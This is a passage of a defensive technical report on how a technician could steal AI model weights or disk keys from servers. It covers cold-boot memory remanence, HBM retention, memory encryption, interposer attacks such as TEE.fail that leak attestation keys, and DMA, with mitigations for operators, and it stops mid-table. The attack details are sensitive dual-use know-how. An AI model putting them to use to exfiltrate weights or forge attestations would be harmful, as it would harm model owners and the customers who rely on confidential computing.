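Most of the success rates above come from simulations in which researchers generated random keys and flipped some of their bits. Yitbarek and colleagues recovered disk keys from DDR4 memory that had actually decayed, but only from a single module with a low loss rate. Banegas and Villanueva-Polanco list the usual assumptions: the attacker has already found the key, knows how the program stores it, has an undamaged copy of any public data, and faces the same two error rates throughout the key. Some of these assumptions may not hold on a server.

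The first difficulty is that scrambling hides the direction of decay. The cells still decay to their ground states, but after descrambling, a decayed cell can appear as an error in either direction. An attacker can undo this effect only by working out the scrambling pattern. If the attacker instead lets a memory controller descramble the data, the capacity limit for RSA would fall from a bit error rate of about 33% to about 24%.

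The methods for AES also assume a complete key schedule. Because servers spread neighbouring 64-byte blocks over several modules, a single stolen module may contain only one block of the schedule. A full block from an AES-256 schedule determines the whole key, but it provides only two stored bits for each key bit, compared with 7.5 in the complete schedule. By the same capacity calculation, the data can reliably identify the key only up to a loss rate of about 30%, down from roughly 75%. At higher loss rates, the attacker would have to test many candidate keys on the encrypted disk.

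Errors in real modules aren't spread evenly. In 3mdeb's tests, the chips on one module decayed at different speeds. On a module like that, a program that assumes one average loss rate would overestimate the reliability of bits from the fastest-decaying chip. But an attacker who keeps the module can measure these differences afterwards. Halderman and colleagues expect this to make error correction more effective, so uneven decay does not necessarily protect the key.

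ECC can make key recovery harder when errors are frequent. Three or more wrong bits in one 72-bit group can look like a single error somewhere else, and the controller then changes a bit that was correct. It can change a 0 to a 1 as well as a 1 to a 0, so a remaining 1 would no longer be almost certain evidence that the bit was originally 1. This happens only if the machine reading the module applies the correction, and a purpose-built reader could record the data and check bits unchanged.

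## What the evidence says about model weights

The methods for repairing damaged keys rely on redundant information, and model weights have almost none. A neural network can keep working with some wrong weights, but apart from the check bits in ECC memory, nothing stored with the weights shows what the correct values were. There is also much less evidence on weights than on keys.

### A network recovered from a Raspberry Pi

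The direct evidence is one study of a very small computer. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a Raspberry Pi that ran image-recognition models with Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. The researchers took the weights from the Pi's main memory, not the stick. Intel's software reads the model on the Pi, decrypting it if necessary, before sending it to the accelerator. The paper calls the Pi's memory SRAM, but a Raspberry Pi's main memory is DRAM, a different technology.

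The team chilled the memory to about −30 °C with an air duster and restarted the Pi with their own software, which worked because the Pi does not clear its memory at start-up. They recovered 99.96% of the data correctly at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. The chip warmed quickly in the 24 °C room, so there was little margin. They put the cost of the attack at less than ten dollars.

The damage was small on any reading, but it isn't clear what the remaining 0.04% measures. The paper also gives the chance of a 1 turning into a 0 as 0.00027%, and of a 0 turning into a 1 as 0.000009%. With 32-bit weights, those figures would put an error in only about 0.0045% of the weights, a ninth of the stated rate. If 0.04% is instead the share of wrong bits, it is almost 300 times what those figures imply.

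Won and colleagues repeated the attack five times and took the majority value of each bit. This hardly helped, because the wrong bits were mostly the same each time. Halderman and colleagues had also found that cells decay in a consistent order.

Each model consisted of a text file describing the architecture and a file of weights. The text file has a strict format, so the team could correct its errors with a syntax checker and a dictionary. They recovered the architecture in all 100 attempts on each of six models, and from it they knew how many weights to look for. Most trained weights lie between −5 and 5, so a value far outside that range was clearly damaged, and the team halved such values until they fell within it.

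The recovered models were at most 0.5% less accurate than the originals on a standard collection of small images. The team also measured fidelity, meaning how closely a copy behaves like the original. They slightly altered images to mislead LeNet-5, an early and very small network, and 97.66% of these images also misled the recovered copy.

#### Repairing a badly damaged copy

In a simulation with more errors, 1% of the one bits turned into zeros and 0.1% of the zero bits into ones. Some models lost up to 70% of their accuracy. At a 70% loss, a model that classified 80% of images correctly would classify only 24% correctly.

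The damaged copies were repaired by knowledge distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Similar images without labels were enough to replace the original training data. The repair also required the original model's outputs for those images, so an attacker would have to be able to query the working model after stealing the damaged copy.

When repaired with 10,000 images from a different collection and the better of two training methods, the six models were 3% to 8% less accurate than the originals. With 5,000 images, one was still almost 14% less accurate, so the paper's claim that the repair brings the accuracy loss below 10% does not always hold. Fidelity after the repair was between 82% and 89% on LeNet-5.

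Damaged weights still seem to be worth stealing. Using a tenth of the original training images, the team repaired one model to within 3.6% of its original accuracy, while the same architecture trained from scratch fell 34% short. The comparison overstates the benefit of having the stolen weights, though, because the repaired copy also learned from the original's outputs and the networks trained from scratch apparently did not.

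Won and colleagues left larger networks to future work, and nobody seems to have published a later or larger cold-boot recovery of a model. *Memory Under Siege*, a 2025 survey of attacks on memory by Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, lists an attack that leaked a neural network's architecture through the processor's cache, but that attack relies on software running on the machine. A model with a trillion weights is about 17 million times larger than LeNet-5, which has roughly 60,000.

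### Where the weights are while a model runs

On a server, the weights usually follow much the same route as on the Raspberry Pi. The serving program reads them from a drive or from network storage into main memory, then copies them to the accelerators, which keep them in HBM. If a model is too large for one accelerator, the program gives each accelerator some of the layers or a slice of every layer.

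Mistral Large 4, for example, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up 1.05 TB at one byte each. Spread evenly over the eight GPUs of a DGX B300, that is about 131 GB per GPU, less than half of what each can hold. The older H100 has 80 GB of HBM according to NVIDIA, so the same model would need at least 14 of them, or two eight-GPU servers. If a technician were repairing one of those servers, its HBM would hold only part of the model.

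Whether main memory also contains the weights depends on the software. Operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory to reread them quickly. This copy is unencrypted even if the drive uses software encryption. The serving program may keep another copy to restart or switch models faster, and some programs run part of a model from main memory when the HBM is too small. Other systems send data directly from the drive to the GPU, so the weights need never be in main memory.

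Data can also remain in memory after a program has finished using it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines what happens to users' prompts when consumer software runs a language model. The software copied each prompt several times, and some copies were still recoverable after the program had released them, because its memory allocator kept the freed memory for reuse. The paper concerns prompts, but weights could remain in a released buffer in the same way. On a busy server, other data would probably soon overwrite parts of a terabyte-sized copy.

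After the model has loaded, operators can measure, without special equipment, how much memory the file cache and the serving program use. If the total is much smaller than the model, main memory cannot contain a complete uncompressed copy.

### HBM as a target

*Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors* (Kwon, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes how manufacturers build HBM2, an earlier generation of this memory, by stacking up to eight DRAM chips on a base chip and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. In one version, the stack is 0.72 mm high and each DRAM chip is 0.05 mm thick. Even the port that manufacturers use to test the memory directly is inaccessible after assembly.

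The HBM stacks are sealed in with the processor, so a technician cannot take them out and read them elsewhere. The technician could remove the whole accelerator, but this would cut power to the HBM, and the only practical way to read the memory after that would be through the accelerator itself.

#### How long HBM keeps its data

Kwon and colleagues tested an HBM2 stack packaged with a programmable Intel chip. They extended the refresh interval to as much as 2.045 seconds at 70 °C, about 32 times the usual 64 milliseconds, and found errors only among the weakest cells. At the temperature rates given earlier, two seconds at 70 °C correspond to 5 to 8 seconds at 50 °C. So HBM2 does not seem to leak charge unusually fast.

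However, the memory had power throughout these tests, and that may matter more than the leakage. *ColumnDisturb* (2025), a study of DDR4 and HBM2 chips, includes a Samsung DDR4 module that went 16 seconds without refresh while powered. Its figures work out at about 416 retention errors per row, or 0.6% if a row has the usual 65,536 bits. The study's tests ran at 85 °C unless otherwise stated. Most of 3mdeb's DDR4 and DDR5 modules lost everything within a few seconds at 18 °C once the power was off. The modules were different, but the contrast suggests that losing power, or the start-up that follows, destroys much of the data. If so, HBM may keep its contents for a much shorter time than Kwon and colleagues' results imply.

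HBM also starts out warm and is difficult to chill. The HBM2 chips in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) averaged 54 °C even when idle. In a server, a heat sink or cooling plate covers the package, so an attacker can't spray the memory directly.

Extreme cold would also hinder an attacker, at least on the kind of chip that Kwon and colleagues used. An Altera support note for these chips gives the minimum operating temperature of HBM2 as 0 °C. Below that, the chip holds its memory controller in reset, so an attacker who had frozen the package would have to let it warm up before reading anything. Other accelerators may behave differently.

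#### What remains after a restart

An accelerator can also erase its memory as it restarts. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), turning the GPU's confidential-computing mode on or off requires a reset, during which the GPU blocks all access to its memory until the firmware has erased it. Nertney says this protects against cold-boot attacks. The paper describes the erasure only for the reset that changes the mode, so operators can't conclude that an H100 erases its HBM at every restart. However, HBM in data-centre GPUs has error correction, so the GPU may have to overwrite it at start-up, as servers with ECC memory do.

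Older graphics hardware cleared its memory less reliably. *The Palinopsia Bug* reports that three out of four laptops did not clear their video memory when they restarted. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2017) recovered credit card numbers and email contents from data that ordinary programs had left in GPU memory. Bellekens, Paul and colleagues, in *Data remanence and digital forensic investigation for CUDA Graphics Processing Units*, warn that a program may be able to read data that an earlier program left on the same GPU.

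*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen, 2024) describes a flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD that let one program read what another had left in local memory, which is small, fast and separate from the GPU's main memory. On an AMD card, each run of a GPU program leaked about 5.5 MB. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, this added up to 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer to another user.

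Most of these attacks need a program running on the GPU while the machine is in service, and a technician without an account cannot start one. The laptop restarts are more relevant, because a technician might be able to restart a server from their own drive. But those tests involved ordinary video memory, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a data-centre accelerator. An operator could run one by filling the HBM with a known pattern, restarting the server in the ways a technician could, and checking how much of the pattern remains.

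### How much an attacker would have to carry

If main memory holds a complete copy of the weights, the copy's size is the first obstacle to recovering it. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 fills at least 16 modules of 64 GiB. At two bytes, it would need 31 of the 32 modules in a DGX B200. A 32-byte key is about 33 billion times smaller than the one-byte copy.

Sixteen modules is a minimum because servers interleave memory. The copy may be spread over all 32 modules, and an attacker who took only some of them would have gaps throughout the model. The operating system also scatters files over whatever memory is free, often in 4 KB pages. At that size, a terabyte of weights would be split into about 256 million pieces, which the attacker would have to put back in order. The operating system's record of where each piece belongs is also in memory and subject to the same decay.

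The data stops decaying once a module is in a working reader, so copying it can take hours. Moving the modules quickly enough is harder. Yitbarek and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to move one chilled module to another machine. At that pace, the last of 16 modules would be without power for 80 seconds. In a 2008 test, a DDR2 module at −50 °C had only 0.18% errors after 80 seconds, but the newer modules that Yitbarek and colleagues tested at −25 °C had lost up to a tenth of their charge after just 5 seconds.

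### What errors do to the weights

A 16-bit weight is correct only if all 16 of its bits are. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, the share of weights with at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 1.6%.

The table gives the same calculation for some of the error rates measured on real memory. It assumes independent errors and no error correction.

| Memory | Bit error rate | 8-bit weights with an error | 16-bit weights with an error |
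|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Newest module of the 2008 tests, 80 s at −50 °C | 0.18% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| DDR3 and DDR4, about 5 s at −25 °C | 0.5–5% | 4–34% | 8–56% |
| 4 GB Kingston DDR4 module, 10 s at room temperature | 6% | 39% | 63% |

How much harm an error does depends on the bit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one bit stores the sign, eight store an exponent that sets the size of the number, and seven store its digits (the fraction). Here is what a single error can do to a weight of 0.0234:

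| Bit | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.0236 |
| Highest fraction bit | 1 to 0 | 0.0156 |
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.0234 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.375 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | Practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | About 8 × 10^36 |

The effect of decay also depends on its direction. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so changing ones to zeros cannot produce the enormous value in the last row. It can only make these weights smaller in magnitude or turn negative ones positive. *ColumnDisturb* examined the direction of retention errors in a Samsung module and found that all of them went from 1 to 0, the less harmful direction. However, cells with the opposite wiring decay from 0 to 1, and on a server with memory scrambling, errors appear in both directions. At a bit error rate of 0.1%,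 about a billion of Mistral Large 4's weights would then have the wrong highest exponent bit, if the copy used this format.

A single error of that kind can be enough to ruin a model. GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, was used to flip the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes the resulting loss of accuracy as massive. The researchers chose that bit deliberately. Decay flips bits at random, but among a trillion weights it will flip the highest exponent bit many times.

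Yet these errors are also the easiest to repair, because no trained model contains a weight of 10^36, and an attacker can replace such values with zero. A weight that has changed from 0.0234 to 0.375 is harder to spot because it still looks plausible. Smaller formats make this problem worse. In a common 8-bit format, an error in the highest exponent bit turns 0.0234 into 6, which does less damage but is not obviously wrong.

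Less visible errors like these probably caused much of the accuracy loss in Won and colleagues' simulation. The team attributed the loss to errors in the fraction bits, which are the most numerous, but such an error changes a weight by at most half its value. Wrong signs and undetected exponent errors can change it by more.

That simulation is also the closest available measure of how many errors a stolen model could contain and still work. Its average bit error rate was about 0.55%, near the lower end of what Yitbarek and colleagues measured on chilled modules. Errors at that rate badly damaged small image classifiers, but large language models may be either more or less robust.

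An attacker with the right reader could correct many of these errors. If 0.1% of the bits read from ECC memory were wrong, the usual correction of one wrong bit per 72-bit group would reduce the share of wrong 16-bit weights from 1.6% to about 0.1%. Further training might repair some of the remaining damage, but would take a great deal of computing power for a model of this size.

### The key to the stored copy

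Because weights are so difficult to recover from memory, a technician might do better to steal the key that decrypts the copy on the server's drives. This assumes that the key and the weights are both in unencrypted main memory.

| | Disk key | Weights of Mistral Large 4, one byte each |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes, or 240 with its key schedule | 1.05 TB |
| Modules needed | One to five, if the attacker knows which | At least 16 |
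| Tolerable bit error rate | About 25% in simulations, with the full key schedule | Unknown; small classifiers suffered badly at 0.55% |
| Also needed | The encrypted copy | The architecture, and the order of the pieces |

The key looks much easier to recover than the weights themselves, and an attacker who gets it obtains an undamaged copy of the weights. But no published experiment has tested this attack on an AI server, and it works only under certain conditions.

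The first assumption is that the key is in main memory. This holds for software encryption while the drive is in use, but the key of a self-encrypting drive may be there only briefly at start-up, if ever. Some operators may instead encrypt the model files separately and fetch the key from another machine when they load the model. If the software properly erases that key after loading, a technician who arrives later will not find it. The decrypted weights may still be in the file cache, though, if the software wrote them to a file.

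The attacker also needs the encrypted weights. On a DGX B300, these could be on the cache drives, which technicians replace routinely. One 3.84 TB drive can hold three copies of Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter, but if the server spreads its files over all eight drives, each holds only a fraction of them. A disk key remains valid until the operator re-encrypts the drive, so an attacker who has copied the key can wait to steal a drive until it fails and leaves the building for disposal. Operators can prevent this by destroying failed drives on site, and changing the key after every repair protects data on drives still in the server.

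If the weights are only on network storage, the disk key does not give a technician access to them. However, the server needs credentials to fetch the model, and these are also in its memory, at least while the model loads. Their usefulness to a technician depends on when they expire and whether the storage system accepts them from another machine.

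## Memory encryption and attacks on a machine that stays powered

On a server with memory encryption, the processor encrypts everything it writes to DRAM and stores the encryption key internally. A technician who steals a memory module without the processor gets only encrypted data and can't recover a disk key from it. This defeats the cold-boot attack, but it works less well against someone who puts a device between the processor and the memory and lets the server run.

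### How the processor encrypts memory

Intel calls its basic version Total Memory Encryption (TME), and AMD calls its own Secure Memory Encryption (SME). Both put the encryption circuit in the memory controller, as *YAVIN* (2026) explains in a discussion of computing inside memory chips. Programs need no changes, because they only ever see decrypted data. The process has four steps:

1. When the server starts, the processor generates a random key and stores it where software cannot read it.
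2. Whenever the processor writes to DRAM, the controller encrypts the data with AES, using the key and the physical address of the data.
3. When the processor reads the data back, the controller decrypts it with the same key and address.
4. When the server resets or loses power, the key disappears, and the next start produces a new one.

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. In simplified form, the controller computes

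stored block = AES(data XOR *T*) XOR *T*,

where *T* is a secret value that it calculates from the block's address. In scrambled memory, an empty block reveals a pattern that many other blocks share. With encryption, an empty block contains AES(*T*) XOR *T*, from which nobody can work out *T* or the key. *T* also differs from one address to the next, so a million empty blocks look like a million unrelated random numbers.

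Memory encryption with a new key at each boot defeats all three forms of the cold-boot attack. After a restart or a brief power cut, the controller decrypts the old data with the new key and gets noise. If the attacker moves the modules to another machine, the key is still in the old server or is gone. Trying every possible 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

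Decay also does more damage to encrypted data than to scrambled data, because one wrong bit ruins a whole 16-byte encrypted block. At the 0.18% error rate of the newest cooled module in the 2008 tests, about a fifth of the blocks would be unreadable even with the key, unless error correction repaired them first.

### What the Intel and AMD features cover

Encrypting all memory with one key protects the data from a thief who takes the modules, but the server's own administrator can still read it, because the administrator's software reads memory through the same controller, which decrypts the data. Confidential computing addresses this by letting a customer run a workload on someone else's server without having to trust its operators. Most such workloads run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the server with others.

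| Feature | What the processor encrypts | Main adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TME | All main memory, with one key | Someone who removes the modules |
| AMD SME | Memory that the operating system marks, or all memory in a "transparent" mode | Someone who removes the modules |
| Intel SGX | Protected parts of individual programs | The server's other software and its administrators |
| Intel TDX | Whole virtual machines, each with its own key | The server's other software and its administrators |
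| AMD SEV-SNP | Whole virtual machines, each with its own key | The server's other software and its administrators |

According to Wilke's doctoral thesis on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, access rules in the processor keep out other software, including the operating system, and encryption defends against physical attacks. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that a workload is running on genuine hardware with these protections on. A customer can check the attestation before sending any secrets.

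A server that supports memory encryption may not be using it. Manufacturers commonly leave TME and AMD's transparent mode for the owner to enable in firmware, though the defaults vary by model and firmware version. Ordinary SME works only if the operating system requests it, and TDX and SEV-SNP protect only virtual machines configured to use them. The firmware settings are the first place to check. Linux also records in its start-up log whether TME or SME is active.

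Neither company promises complete protection against physical attack. Intel describes its server memory encryption as giving limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, but no integrity or replay protection. The processor may therefore fail to detect that someone has altered the encrypted data, or may accept an old version that someone has put back. These gaps don't help a cold-boot attacker, who only wants to read a module that has lost power, but they matter for a machine that is still running.

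### Keeping keys in processor registers

Before processors could encrypt memory, programmers tried to keep disk keys out of it. One alternative was to use registers, the small storage cells inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. Unlike memory modules, registers cannot be unplugged. TRESOR, which Müller, Freiling and Dewald published in 2011, modifies Linux to keep the disk key in registers normally reserved for finding programming errors. It recomputes the round keys whenever it needs them. Its developers report that it is no slower than ordinary AES software on processors with built-in AES instructions.

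*Security Through Amnesia* (Simmons, 2011) presented Loop-Amnesia, which stored a random master key in the registers that count performance events. These registers held only 128 bits, enough for one key, so Loop-Amnesia used the master key to encrypt any number of disk keys, which could then stay in memory. For each disk operation, the program prevented other software from interrupting it, decrypted the disk key in registers, processed the data and cleared those registers.

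Disk access became about half as fast, and the prototype could use only one processor core because each core has its own registers. Simmons suggested that a production version could briefly put the master key in memory, let every core copy it, and then erase it. The owner also could not use the performance-measuring tools that normally use those registers.

Simmons tested Loop-Amnesia by searching the memory of a running machine rather than carrying out a cold-boot attack. The search found the key when the machine ran the original disk-encryption software, but only the encrypted version when it ran Loop-Amnesia. Such a search is a reasonable substitute for a real attack, since a key that isn't in intact memory won't be in decayed memory either. However, a search at one moment can miss a brief leak. Simmons acknowledges that certain hardware interrupts, which software cannot block, could in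 theory copy key data into memory.

In the best-known attack on TRESOR, TRESOR-HUNT (Blass and Robertson, 2012), a device with direct access to memory inserts code into the running operating system, and this code copies the key out of the registers. The attack does not depend on remanence. TRESOR and similar programs protect only the disk key. Decrypted files, including any model weights in the file cache, stay in ordinary memory, so memory encryption is the better choice on a server that supports it.

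### Volt Boot: keeping the chip's own memory alive

Both approaches rely on the processor losing its secrets when the power goes off. Registers and caches, the processor's fast working memory, consist of static RAM (SRAM). An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of transistors instead of a capacitor, so it needs no refresh but loses the bit almost immediately without power.

Cooling hardly helps preserve the contents of a processor's caches when the power is cut. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2022) kept a Raspberry Pi 4 in a temperature chamber for an hour and then cut its power for a few milliseconds. Even at −40 °C, about half the bits in its caches were wrong afterwards, as chance alone would produce. Earlier research had found only partial retention for a few milliseconds below −110 °C.

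The two researchers therefore tried to keep the memory powered. Modern chips draw power through several separate supplies, so that parts of the chip can run at different voltages or switch off. In their attack, Volt Boot, an external source powers the on-chip memory while the rest of the machine loses power. The machine then restarts with the attacker's software, which reads what the memory still holds.

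They tested three small Arm-based boards.

| On-chip memory | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| First-level caches, test program without an operating system | All of the data |
| First-level data cache under Linux, 4 KB of test data | All of the data |
| The same cache, 32 KB of test data | 86% to 92%, because other programs had displaced the rest |
| Vector registers, which some encryption programs use for keys | All of the data |
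| Internal working memory of a multimedia chip | All but 2.7%, which the start-up firmware had overwritten |
| Second-level caches on the two Raspberry Pis | Nothing, because the graphics core had overwritten them |

Software that wipes secrets at shutdown doesn't help, because a sudden power cut stops it from running. Mahmod and Hicks recommend that chips reset their internal memory at every start, or refuse to start software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. The boards they examined rarely reset this memory.

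There is little evidence that the attack works on servers. Mahmod and Hicks argue that it could work on any chip with suitably separate power supplies and note that server processors also contain SRAM, but they tested no server processors and did not try to recover a memory-encryption key. TRESOR's developers found that PC processors set their registers to zero at every reset, so the result for Arm registers may not apply to TRESOR. A technician would also have to attach a power source to the motherboard of a running server and then start unauthorised software on it.

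### DRAM that erases itself

Memory chips could erase their own contents when power returns. *Dataplant* (Orosa, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for ordinary DRAM, and *CODIC* (Orosa, Wang and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea further. A module with such chips would erase itself in any machine the attacker put it in, including a purpose-built reader that skips the usual clearing.

The proposals change the timing of signals that the chip already uses to read a cell. One version of CODIC turns on the two halves of the cell's amplifier at different times, which always drives the cell to the same value. Another sets the cell's capacitor to half the supply voltage, so the next read gives a 0 or 1 that depends on tiny manufacturing differences, not on the old data.

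The team estimates that CODIC would erase the memory twice as fast as the best earlier method and use 1.7 times less energy. For Dataplant, the team gives speedups of both 19.5 and 34 times, apparently from different comparisons. These figures concern the delay at power-on, since the mechanism adds no overhead while the machine runs.

The evidence for the erasure comes from simulations. Both studies also used 136 real DRAM chips, but mainly to test another application, identifying a chip by its manufacturing differences. Neither study built a module that erases itself, and an operator could not add the feature to existing memory. CODIC's designers mainly targeted low-power devices, for which they considered the overhead of memory encryption too high.

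Self-erasing memory would also depend on the module losing power. If an attacker kept it powered during the move, as Jiang and colleagues tried to do, the chips would not power on again, and the erasure might never start.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Attacks on a running machine exploit a weakness that cold-boot attackers cannot use. The ciphertext in server memory depends only on the data, the address and the key, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. The next table shows an invented example with shortened values.

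| Time | Address | Data | Ciphertext in DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0000 | 7CA1 |
| 2 | 500 | 0001 | 3E58 |
| 3 | 500 | 0000 | 7CA1 |
| 4 | 501 | 0000 | B90F |

Someone who watches the traffic can tell that the data at address 500 changed and then changed back. If they know what the program wrote at times 1 and 2, they can build a dictionary of known ciphertexts for that address and use it to decrypt later writes of those values without the key. A cold-boot attacker has only one snapshot of each address, so they have no other ciphertext from that address to compare it with.

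The dictionary is useful only when the data can take few values. A 16-byte block of model weights holds eight 16-bit numbers, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Watching the traffic is therefore a poor way to read weights, though it works well for following a program that uses a secret key in small, predictable steps.

Intel's earlier SGX design for desktops and laptops did not have this weakness, because the encryption also changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The older design protected at most 512 MB, while server versions support up to 1 TB. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 is about two thousand times the size of the 512 MB limit.

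Memory encryption also leaves the addresses readable. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who watches the connection between processor and memory can reconstruct a detailed pattern of which memory a program uses, even if the data is unreadable. Some programs reveal secrets through that pattern alone.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

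*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes the first low-cost attack of this family, which used no device between module and socket. One-time access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment let attackers create aliases, which are two addresses that lead to the same place in DRAM. Software could then use one address to reach data that the processor protected only at the other. The attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD responded by adding a start-up check for aliases, which Intel's server versions of SGX and TDX already had.

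Three studies in 2025 used an interposer, a circuit placed between a memory module and its socket. The interposer in Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, behaves normally during the start-up check and creates aliases later. According to *Past the Perimeter* (2026), TU Graz's announcement of a talk about this work, the attack defeats the firmware defences against BadRAM. KU Leuven put the cost of the hardware at less than 50 euros.

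Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, which use interposers that only record traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the team built the WireTap device from second-hand electronics. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

| Attack | Memory | Hardware cost | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained |
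|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory accesses | Read and write access to memory under SGX protection |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | An attestation key for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

The low prices matter because people had dismissed such attacks as laboratory work. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in their summary of *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of recording memory traffic at around $170,000.

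#### How the attestation key leaked

To sign an attestation, the processor's software does a calculation with a secret number. It first computes a small table of intermediate results, then works through the secret a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose the next table entry. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program filled the table. They then matched the ciphertexts that the program used later against these, and each match gave them a few bits of the secret. They recovered the key from a single signature.

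The researchers obtained the key from a machine whose security status was fully up to date. With it, they could sign false attestations for programs that ran without any protection, and customers' software would accept them.

A forged attestation may be more useful to a thief than anything in the server's memory. If a model's owner releases the weights, or the key to them, to any machine with a valid attestation, an attacker can present a forged one and receive a perfect copy, without having to deal with decay, interleaving or terabytes of fragments. Chuang and colleagues did not steal a model this way, but they extracted secrets from real software. In one case, they took a key from a single computer in a blockchain network and used it to obtain the master key shared by all the network's computers.

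#### Why a technician could not do this alone

The TEE.fail attack requires a modified operating system as well as an interposer. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which gives 16 channels with DDR5, and the team's equipment could monitor only one. The team therefore had to modify the operating system to place the target data on that channel, force the data out of the processor's caches, and pause the program at the right moments. Schneier also lists a compromised operating system kernel among the requirements, and says the attack takes three minutes.

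A technician without an account cannot make those changes. The researchers assumed an attacker who also controls the server's software, which makes sense for confidential computing because it is meant to protect customers from the operator. For an operator who owns both the servers and the model, the main danger is a technician who works with an administrator, or with someone who has already broken into the system.

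On a server without memory encryption, a recording interposer would record data that the processor has at most scrambled, and the technician might not need any control over the software. The interposer would still record only one channel's traffic, so it might miss a particular key, but a server reads and writes its busiest data repeatedly.

### The vendors' replies and the follow-up in 2026

In its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on all three studies and did not assign the first two an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In its notice on TEE.fail, Intel lists the 4th and 5th generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

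Some newer Intel processors, including 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 models with performance cores, have a mode that partly protects against aliases by adding a cryptographic check to encrypted memory. Intel recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel does not recommend the mode as protection against recording, and a check on whether data has changed would not hide repeated ciphertexts.

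A complete fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption circuit of existing processors. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware solution is unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes that organisations endorse particular machines. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list.

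Such checks help against someone who runs a manipulated server at home, but they do little against a dishonest technician, because the server is where it should be and has the right processor in it. The operator still has to make sure nobody has added anything to the machine.

An attacker can also obtain an attestation key without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers first exploited a flaw in how the processor decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on its built-in security processor. They then bypassed the access controls on the chip's permanent storage and read the secret seed for its attestation keys. Operators who rely on attestation therefore have to follow software vulnerabilities as closely as physical ones.

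### What Nvidia's confidential computing protects

The main copy of the weights is in HBM, which the Intel and AMD features do not cover. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. In the H100 generation, a confidential virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange over PCI Express, the standard connection for expansion cards, so a device on that connection would capture only ciphertext. The later Blackwell generation can also encrypt NVLink connections between GPUs.

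The H100 does not encrypt its HBM, so the weights are readable there while the model runs. The GPU protects them by blocking outside access. This relies on the HBM being in the same package as the processor, where nobody can insert an interposer by hand. De Meulemeester and Wilke consider such highly integrated memory one of the few fundamental solutions, along with stronger encryption, but note that the integration limits capacity and flexibility.

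A false attestation can bypass the GPU's protection without touching the HBM. Chuang and colleagues presented the NVIDIA attestation of a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine. Together with their forged TDX attestation, this let them run AI software unprotected while it appeared to have passed both checks. The GPU's own encryption did not prevent this because the weakness was in how the software linked the two attestations.

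### Direct memory access

An attacker can also read memory through an expansion slot. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA) to copy data to and from main memory without involving the processor's cores, and a malicious device can use it to copy secrets from a running server. The memory stays powered, so its contents do not decay, and TME does not help because the memory controller decrypts the data before passing it on. The defence is the IOMMU, a circuit that restricts each device to the parts of memory that the operating system has assigned to it. The IOMMU must be on from early in start-up, and its rules must be strict. Operators should apply these rules to drive bays as well as card slots, since many modern drives use PCI Express and technicians can often replace them without shutting the server down. TDX and SEV-SNP also deny ordinary devices access to the private memory of a confidential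 virtual machine.

### One visit or a device left in place

For a data centre, the practical difference between these attacks is what has to remain in the server after the technician leaves.

| Attack | What stays in the server | Access to software | Most direct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module transplant | Nothing, but modules are missing | None | Memory encryption |
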